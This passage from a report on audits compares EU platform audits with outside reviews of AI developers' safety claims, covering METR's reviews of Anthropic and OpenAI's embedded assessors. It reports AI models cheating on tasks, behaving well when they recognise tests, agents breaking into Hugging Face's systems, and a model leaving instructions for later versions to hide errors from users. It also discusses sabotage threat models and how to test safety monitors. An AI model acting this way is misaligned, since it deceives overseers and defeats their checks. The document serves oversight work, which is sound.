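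The online marketplace Temu had no published audit to compare with the Commission's findings. The Commission fined Temu over its risk assessment and later made a preliminary finding that its safeguards were also inadequate. One problem, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), was that Temu required safety test reports for only a very small share of products and often did not check them.

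These cases cannot show how often auditors wrongly clear a platform, because the auditors mostly declined to judge the duties the Commission was investigating. A fairer test would compare auditors' positive conclusions with later checks by others.

In the 2025 audit round, 80% of the conclusions on the basic duty to keep an advertising archive were positive. In June 2026 Germany's federation of consumer organisations examined the archives of AliExpress, Amazon, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and Zalando, and found that none fully met the requirements. etailment's *DSA-Werbearchive* (2026) reports that the search function was limited or unusable at all seven, and that some of the information was missing or incorrect. The federation looked at a later period and may interpret the law more strictly than the auditors did, but the gap is large enough to justify comparing the auditors' tests with the federation's.

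### Disputes over the audits

The auditors' habit of withholding conclusions comes from guidance by the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for leaving these duties out. EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully. Under the Commission's rules, an auditor who doubts a company's information should do more testing.

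Auditors never have all the evidence that other people hold, but they can limit their conclusions to what they found. American accountants do much the same when a client faces a major lawsuit, giving an opinion and drawing attention to the uncertainty. The comparison is imperfect because the Commission is investigating the same question the platform's auditor has to answer. If the Commission holds decisive evidence, it could share it with the auditor in confidence. The auditor could at least publish the results of the tests it could run.

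X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the open investigation and the unclear law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, whose industry body had already advised members to withhold such conclusions. The Act allows companies to change auditors, which can protect independence but can also let a company get rid of a critic. The Commission could require any company that replaces an auditor after a negative conclusion to explain why, and require the new auditor to follow up on the previous auditor's findings.

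Holznagel's other main criticism is of the audit criteria. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and its assurance report let Meta define ambiguous terms. For its criteria, EY mostly copied the text of the law and added Meta's definitions. For Facebook, a "timely" decision on a user's complaint meant one made within 72 hours. Users "frequently" posted illegal content if they did so seven times in a year, and the penalty then started at a 24-hour block.

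The auditors have a partial defence, because the Commission's own rules require them to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. In its comments on the draft rules, CCIA Europe (2023), a technology trade association, had also asked for flexible audits that relied on existing practice. KPMG says that auditors need more guidance on systemic risks. Holznagel replies that a company can supply its measurements without deciding what the law means, and that an auditor who accepts the company's interpretation is checking compliance with that interpretation rather than with the law.

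He is right about the auditor's task, but publishing the definitions is still useful because anyone can now argue that 72 hours is too slow or that seven offences are too many.

The auditors' disclaimers about algorithms are harder to defend. In its YouTube report, EY gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. The company's risk assessment has to cover how the algorithm affects users. An auditor who has no view on how the algorithm operates has little basis for deciding whether the company assessed those effects properly, even if the auditor vouches only for the assessment and not for the algorithm.

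These questions will soon apply to an AI developer, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The Commission did so because ChatGPT can search the web in response to users' requests. The extra duties apply from January 2027, and under the Commission's timetable the auditor has a year from then to complete the first report. Under the rules, an auditor of a service built on large language models must first examine the company's controls, then choose further tests according to how robust those controls are.

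## METR's reviews of Anthropic and the proposed assurance levels for AI

EU law makes large platforms open their records to an auditor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, volunteered for a similar outside review. In 2025 it began writing reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and it invited an outside organisation, METR, to examine the evidence and reasoning.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do on their own. It runs on donations and takes no payment for this work, although companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. Unlike the certifiers of factories and breast implants, METR therefore has no fee to lose if it criticises Anthropic. But Anthropic decides what METR can examine, so METR could lose its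 access.

METR calls these documents reviews, but they don't follow the accountants' standard for review engagements. For each main claim in Anthropic's report, METR judges whether Anthropic presents the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. METR grades each problem as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem is one likely to change the report's main conclusion, and METR found none in its first three reviews.

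| | Summer 2025 report | Report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research, February 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | The same for Opus 4.6 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research |
| Start of review to publication | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | 6 March to 8 May 2026 |
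| METR's verdict | Agrees | Agrees, with two major objections to the evidence | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Checked the text and changed nothing | Could veto it, and had METR reword one point | Could veto it, and changed nothing |

("Sabotage" here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR gives dates for its work but not the hours it took.)

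### The first review

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, such as quietly spoiling safety research. They argued that the model was too unreliable at long tasks to do much damage, could not consistently hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its judgement to depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

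METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. When METR published, it had interviewed only one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak support for a whole checklist, since an honest employee may share the company's mistakes.

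At least one of Anthropic's answers turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for what it writes may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was a management representation, and METR's follow-up question improved it because Anthropic was willing to look again and report what it found.

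METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability, but Anthropic redacted it from the public version. METR thought the redaction appropriate, but said that this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. The public therefore had to trust METR's reading of a number that METR had taken from Anthropic.

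METR's review improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic addressed many of them. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without writing them down, or might recognise a test and behave well in it. METR still thought this was unlikely to create much risk, because the model's abilities were limited.

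METR's conclusion is imprecise because its summary agrees that the risk is "low", while its detailed assessment agrees that it is "very low". Anthropic later used these as two different ratings. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Readers need a definition of each rating to know what METR endorsed.

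### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

In 2026 METR examined a similar claim about a more capable model. It read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and asked more than two dozen written questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two major objections.

The first concerns Anthropic's tests for misalignment, many of which put the model in an invented situation to see whether it misbehaved. METR expected that models could recognise such situations as artificial, so good behaviour in them would be weak evidence of alignment. More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model noticed it was being tested and how this changed its behaviour.

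METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. The company relied mainly on a small survey of its staff.

METR was "uncertain" about one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is independent of Anthropic's tests, but it is better for some dangers than others. For example, if a model subtly weakened safety research inside Anthropic, the public might not notice for a long time.

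METR also used results from its own tests, which measured the length of tasks the models could complete. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warned that it had used different infrastructure and different checks for the two models, so the comparison is rough. But Anthropic had not chosen these tasks, and METR listed the cheating among the reasons to suspect that Anthropic's assessment had missed other misbehaviour.

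METR dropped or reduced some of its objections after private exchanges with Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then reduced its objection from significant to minor. Readers can see that METR changed its mind and roughly why, but they cannot inspect the scan or the check.

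Anthropic redacted five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that part of one passage could safely be public, but that none of the redacted material had much influence on its conclusions.

After reading METR's draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its updated review. Companies often correct their accounts in the same way before the auditor signs. Unlike most auditors, METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see how its criticism affected the report.

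The weakest part of the arrangement was Anthropic's right to veto publication. If a company can suppress bad reviews, the good ones that are published are less informative. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if a veto had kept it from being published. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### A survey of 16 employees

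The third review covered the risk that AI models might automate research and development, and so speed up progress in AI or other hazardous fields. Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. It based the claim mainly on the staff survey, because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's automated tests that they could no longer establish a limit on the model's abilities.

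Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace one of its entry-level researchers within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers. METR asked for more detail for its next review and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a no because they were "clearly answering something different". The true result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer. One missing answer in 16 changes the result little, but METR had examined the same survey a few weeks earlier and repeated the company's summary.

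METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found larger problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely.
- Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. If some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out.
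- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Employees may be poor judges of such questions. METR had found in earlier experiments that people estimate AI's effect on their own work badly.

METR suggested a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. It also objected that AI could dangerously accelerate research without completely replacing researchers. For example, progress could become much faster if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

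METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone. It still agreed with the claim because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model doing so. METR (2026) published one review of the report as it stood and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the first.

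METR agreed with Anthropic that the claim was probably true, but its more important finding was that the company had not shown this. The same survey method might fail to give a warning about a more capable model. ISAE 3000 would have required Anthropic to have its own reasonable basis for the claim.

### The reviews of late 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October and one of its automated research section on 5 November. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the report covers events only up to 15 July. The reviews therefore appeared about 14 and 16 weeks after the end of the period they covered, a long delay for a company that releases a new model every few months.

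According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace. METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). This criticism is more serious than one about a survey, because it concerns what the company told the public.

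METR published a longer investigation of the same subject on the same day. It had worked from 12 August to 29 October with data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and had interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the main estimates:

- By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times.
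- AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, although METR considered this number very uncertain.
- Employees in informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Anthropic's published estimate of the acceleration had been 1.7 times. METR's was higher because it included Anthropic's unreleased models, which no outsider could have measured without access.

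METR measured the subject itself and reported its own result, rather than checking a document that Anthropic had written, as it had before. Accountants would call this a direct engagement. METR had done the same in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An examiner who does the measuring does not have to start from the company's choice of arguments, but still depends on the company for data.

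Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

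His second reason is serious, and the 2019 order against Facebook shows that a regulator can at least read what a company hides from everyone else. Anthropic could offer a partial substitute by letting a second independent group read the unredacted evidence and say whether it supports METR's estimates. Anthropic would not have to make any secrets public, and readers would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

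In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to what its own risk staff had, so they can look up records instead of asking for summaries. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design, which is a much narrower power than the veto it replaces.

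### Four proposed levels

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues proposed a common scale for such work in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels require more time and deeper access, and rely less on the company's own statements.

A level 1 audit examines particular AI systems for a limited time. The auditors see some confidential material but still rely heavily on what the company provides. They can find weak arguments, gaps in the evidence and inconsistent answers, as METR did, but they could easily miss a well-prepared false answer.

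Level 2 gives auditors more access and extends the audit to how the whole company manages risk. They can check more of the company's statements against its records, and so catch errors and omissions that a level 1 audit would miss. Brundage and his colleagues present it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 3 requires still deeper access and stronger checks against concealment. Level 4 is continuous, and auditors should be able to trust its results even if the company is trying to deceive them. Governments might want that level if they had signed a treaty on AI and did not trust each other.

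Brundage and his colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. At an assumed $300 an hour, $600,000 pays for 2,000 hours of work, less than a tenth of the time Price Waterhouse spent auditing McKesson & Robbins in 1937.

They count METR's first review among the first level 1 audits, but concede that level 1 would not meet some other fields' standards for an audit. In this report's terms, level 1 is limited-scope assurance. The label matters because many readers will see the word "audit" without the level. Facebook's privacy assessments caused similar confusion.

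The scale would make it easier to compare companies, since "an outside expert reviewed our safety work" can currently refer to very different kinds of review. But like accountants' levels of assurance, the scale describes the examination, not its result, so any public statement would also need to include the subject of the review and its conclusion.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives third-party assessment a more modest role, as a complement to a developer's own work that can confirm a result or supply expertise the developer lacks. That suits a technical question, such as whether a model can help with a dangerous experiment. But if the developer chooses which questions outsiders assess, the answers don't amount to an opinion on the company.

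### Abstraction errors

Brundage and his colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a mistake about what a finding covers, as when readers take a sound conclusion about one system to be a conclusion about the company.

It would be wrong to cite METR's first or third review as saying "METR agrees that Anthropic's risk is very low," because each review has a narrower scope. The first covers sabotage by two models, but not the use of Claude to make a weapon or the theft of a model. The third covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, when that review appeared, and METR stated that its conclusion did not apply to it.

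The mistake is harder to avoid with AI than with relief valves. A model's behaviour depends on its tools, its instructions, the monitoring around it and the people who respond to alarms. Suppose an examiner finds that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the company then gives a research team a version without the refusal training, connected to its internal code. The finding is still true of the version the examiner tested, but it can't be applied to the more dangerous one.

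Examiners can reduce the problem by starting with the company. They would list every model in use, including unreleased ones, and every important way staff and customers use them, then decide what to test. METR (2025) announced a plan to do roughly this, with regular assessments of each developer's overall risk of losing control of its AI systems. Examiners can't test every model in depth in such an assessment, so they have to say which ones they left out.

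### A safety gate with 40 releases

An invented example shows how the depth of the work and the completeness of the list affect a claim about a company's conduct. An AI developer requires each new version of a model to pass a set of safety tests, called a gate, before its employees may use it. The company states that all 40 of its internal releases last year passed, but 4 did not.

An examiner picks three releases at random and reads their records. The chance that all three are among the 36 good ones is

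36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 = 72.3%

so the examiner has only a 27.7% chance of finding a failure. (The earlier formula for spot tests gives a similar answer for three records but becomes inaccurate when the sample is a large share of the list.) The last column below shows how many failures could remain after a clean result, at the same 95% confidence as before.

| Random records checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 4 failures | Failures that a clean result could leave |
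|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.7% | Up to 24 |
| 10 | 70.0% | Up to 9 |
| 20 | 94.7% | Up to 4 |
| 40 | 100% | None |

If three records are clean, the examiner can state that those three releases passed but has almost no basis for a statement about all 40. A single failure would show that the company's claim is false, although the examiner would have to read more records to learn how often the gate failed.

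Sampling saves little money on a list this short. If reading a record takes four hours, all 40 take 160 hours, or $48,000 at $300 an hour. That is less than a sixth of the cost of the cheapest level 1 audit. An examiner who checks only three was probably short of access or time and should say so in the report.

Now suppose an engineer gave a 41st version to a small research team and never entered it on the list. The examiner can't find it by checking the listed records, even all 40. They need a list from another source, such as the logs of which model versions ran on the company's computers, because any version that employees used must have run somewhere. If the same team keeps both the logs and the release list, the examiner also has to check that nobody could have edited the logs.

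The records may also be wrong. A version might be marked "passed" even though a manager waived a failed test, or the tests ran a day after employees got the model. The examiner should decide beforehand whether either case counts as a pass, and should rerun the tests on a few versions to check the recorded results.

On the Brundage scale, a level 1 auditor might receive the company's list and ask for several records. A level 2 auditor should be able to choose the records and compare the list with the computer logs. A level 4 system might automatically register every new version as it starts to run, with no way for the company to switch this off. Even with such a system, all 41 versions could pass a gate whose tests were too easy.

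### The case for existing standards

AI examiners do not have to invent everything about their profession. Several of the rules in ISAE 3000 would have improved METR's reviews:

- **Defined criteria.** "Very low but not negligible" has no stated boundary, so two practitioners could apply it differently.
- **A stated level of assurance.** "We agree" sounds like the positive opinion of a full audit. METR describes its work in detail, but a reader of the summary cannot tell how much confidence the phrase is meant to carry.
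- **Control of the report.** The practitioner is responsible for the conclusion, so the client should have no veto over it.

The rules would also help with a dispute about Anthropic's own policy. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis. An assurance engagement would require both sides to agree first on how to measure acceleration, over what period and with which models. An outsider would then sign a conclusion on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

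But following accountancy standards would not make up for a badly designed examination, as PwC's work at Facebook showed. A standard conclusion can also leave out details that METR's reviews include. Readers learned far more from METR's list of objections to a survey of 16 people than they would have from the phrase "nothing has come to our attention".

The two approaches suit different claims. A practitioner could use an ISAE 3000 engagement at reasonable assurance to examine whether every internal release passed its gate, because that is a question about the past with a definite answer. METR's form of review is better for judging whether a model will help to cause a catastrophe, because experts can reasonably dispute such a forecast and METR publishes the arguments and disagreements along with the verdict. A developer could commission both and use the assurance engagement to support the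 risk review, so that the experts judging the risk would not have to take the company's word for which models it had released and tested.

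## OpenAI's outside assessors in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI agreed to show internal material to METR and four other outside organisations. The terms varied by assessor, and some restrict what evidence the assessors can see or what findings the public can see. Accountants have firm rules about what an examiner may conclude under such restrictions, and those rules help show which of OpenAI's terms matter.

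OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has used independent testers since the launch of GPT-4. Outsiders often received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger of that internal use depends partly on how well the company monitors it.

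### Six days on site

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days, which is at most 18 person-days of work.

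The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their August report, the investigators warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Investigators can measure this weakness by checking what the agents discard. Suppose the agents sort 10,000 logs and pass on 200 as relevant. A person who reads only those 200 can spot logs that were wrongly included but not relevant ones that were left out. If they also read a random 299 of the other 9,800 and find nothing relevant, the agents have probably missed no more than about 98 logs. At ten minutes a log, this check takes 50 hours, more than a third of the time the three investigators had on site.

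More time would not have solved every problem. Greenblatt also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are doing when many of them work together.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but had escorts and worked on OpenAI's devices. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions.

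Readers of that summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything. When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it could at least describe the redactions and judge their importance.

METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. They reported this as OpenAI's statement and said they had not verified it. An accountant would treat a management representation the same way.

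### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 several AI leaders called for companies to control the pace of AI development. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders proposed, as a first step, that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Anthropic promised to do so, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the findings when making decisions.

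Within days, Anthropic announced its first partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture's evaluators were to have employee-like access, but that another part of Anthropic already worked with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation. Neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Anthropic's later arrangement with METR avoids that conflict because METR takes no payment.

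OpenAI's promise came into doubt in October, when the company dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. thezvi, a commentator on AI, writes that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was being negotiated at all, since Altman had already promised much more.

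The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were justified. But employees deciding whether to speak frankly to an outsider are likely to remember them.

### Four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

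Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any assessor's terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) outlines Apollo's terms, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of all four assessors. Many of METR's and Goodfire's terms remain unclear.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | What do models' internal workings reveal during training? |
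| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Versions of the model from that run, with its logs and monitoring records | "Deep access" to models and systems, without a definition |
| Payment | Unclear | None, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace | None under METR's general policy, apart from free use of models | Unclear |
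| Who approves the assessor's staff | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who chooses the interviewees | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| What the assessor can publish | Two reports | One report, with results on released models only | Findings, after redaction | Lessons from the work as it proceeds |

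(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.)

Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to assurance. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to debug models and improve training. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but that is different from giving the public a conclusion about OpenAI.

METR can decide what to look for within the training run, but OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to study internal incidents. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI the week of the announcement, says that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

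As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even if the assessments are done well, OpenAI could not properly cite them to support a public statement that it complies with its safety policy.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo had proposed in September that evaluators should verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Accountants would call this an attestation engagement. Its pilot covers four claims about "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's controls:

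- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI had already published a possible example of subversion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, during training a model called GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo needs a precise definition of subversion to decide whether such instructions count.

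The claim about detectable reasoning also needs a measure. Apollo could plant 100 examples of subversive reasoning in the records and count how many the monitors flag. If the monitors flag all 100, Apollo can say with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 3% of examples like those. This would be good evidence about obvious cases, but real subversion might be harder to spot than anything the testers planted.

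One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. To support the claim, Apollo would need records from every system where employees ran the models, and would need to know that the monitors work. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. It can also withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, although it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they look bad.

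Apollo was reportedly unhappy with these limits by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

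If Meinke is right, the pilot is much narrower than the assessments Apollo Research has called for. Apollo defines a training-run assessment as an in-depth analysis that can cover intermediate versions of a model, its training data and rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs. Seeing one part of one model's training could support a conclusion about that part, but not the general claim that training did not encourage subversion.

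### What employees can tell an assessor

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, objects that employees help outsiders see what they would otherwise miss. She adds that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

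OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that embedded evaluations do not yet have agreed standards. It expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors already have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Adding more approved interviews may help less than letting employees come forward on their own. Suppose three of the 50 people on a training team know that a monitor failed for a weekend. If Apollo interviews ten of the 50 at random, there is a 50% chance that it will miss all three. If OpenAI picks the ten, it could leave out all three, on purpose or by accident. But if Apollo accepts private approaches, and each of the three independently has an even chance of making one, there is an 87.5% chance that it will hear about the failure. An employee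 who knows that Apollo must tell OpenAI first is less likely to approach it.

Apollo also cannot publish information from employee conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Part of this rule is sensible, because an employee may be mistaken and an auditor would also look for better evidence than a single remark. If the monitoring records show a gap that weekend, Apollo can publish the finding without OpenAI's help.

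The difficulty arises if those records fall outside the period Apollo can examine. OpenAI has much less reason to confirm damaging statements than reassuring ones. If it declines, readers may learn that an attestation is missing but not that it concerned a broken monitor. But Apollo now has grounds to doubt that OpenAI would have detected subversion, so it should not give a clean conclusion on that claim, just as the accountants in the 1136 Tenants' case could not ignore the missing invoices they had noticed.

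### Results about internal models

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If it found that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% from an internal one, its public report could include only the 90% figure.

Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management would learn about the 40% and could act on it. Transluce also announced the restriction in advance, so careful readers of the public report will know that it covers only released models. But Apollo's main objection to testing finished models was that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. The public report will therefore omit the models that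 most need outside testing.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep unreleased products secret from competitors. It could do this by delaying publication until it releases the model, or for a fixed period if it never does. A permanent ban goes further than this purpose requires.

### Confidentiality or a scope limitation

A scope limitation leads to a qualified conclusion, or to a disclaimer if its possible effects are pervasive. A restriction that only keeps evidence from readers is usually ordinary confidentiality. For example, an auditor sees a company's contracts and payroll without publishing them.

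| Restriction | Likely consequence under the accountants' rules |
|---|---|
| OpenAI vets assessors for security risks and conflicts of interest | Ordinary confidentiality, unless it excludes somebody whose expertise the work needs |
| Assessors have escorts and use OpenAI's devices | Ordinary confidentiality, if they can still choose what to examine |
| OpenAI redacts trade secrets that the assessor has seen | Ordinary confidentiality, if the report still explains the conclusion |
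| OpenAI withholds records of one system or one short period | Qualified conclusion, if the gap is material and other evidence cannot fill it |
| OpenAI chooses the interviewees | Qualified conclusion, if the claim depends partly on what staff know and records cannot replace the interviews |
| OpenAI shows one part of a model's training, but the claim covers all training | Disclaimer |
| The assessor may not report results on some of the models in the claim | Narrower claim, agreed before the work begins |

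Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing its results on internal models. This restriction does not fit the usual categories because Transluce will have the evidence. If it learned that a claim was false for an internal model, a qualified or disclaimed conclusion would wrongly suggest that it lacked evidence. It would need to report the error, which its agreement forbids. Transluce can avoid this conflict only by limiting its public conclusion to released models from the start.

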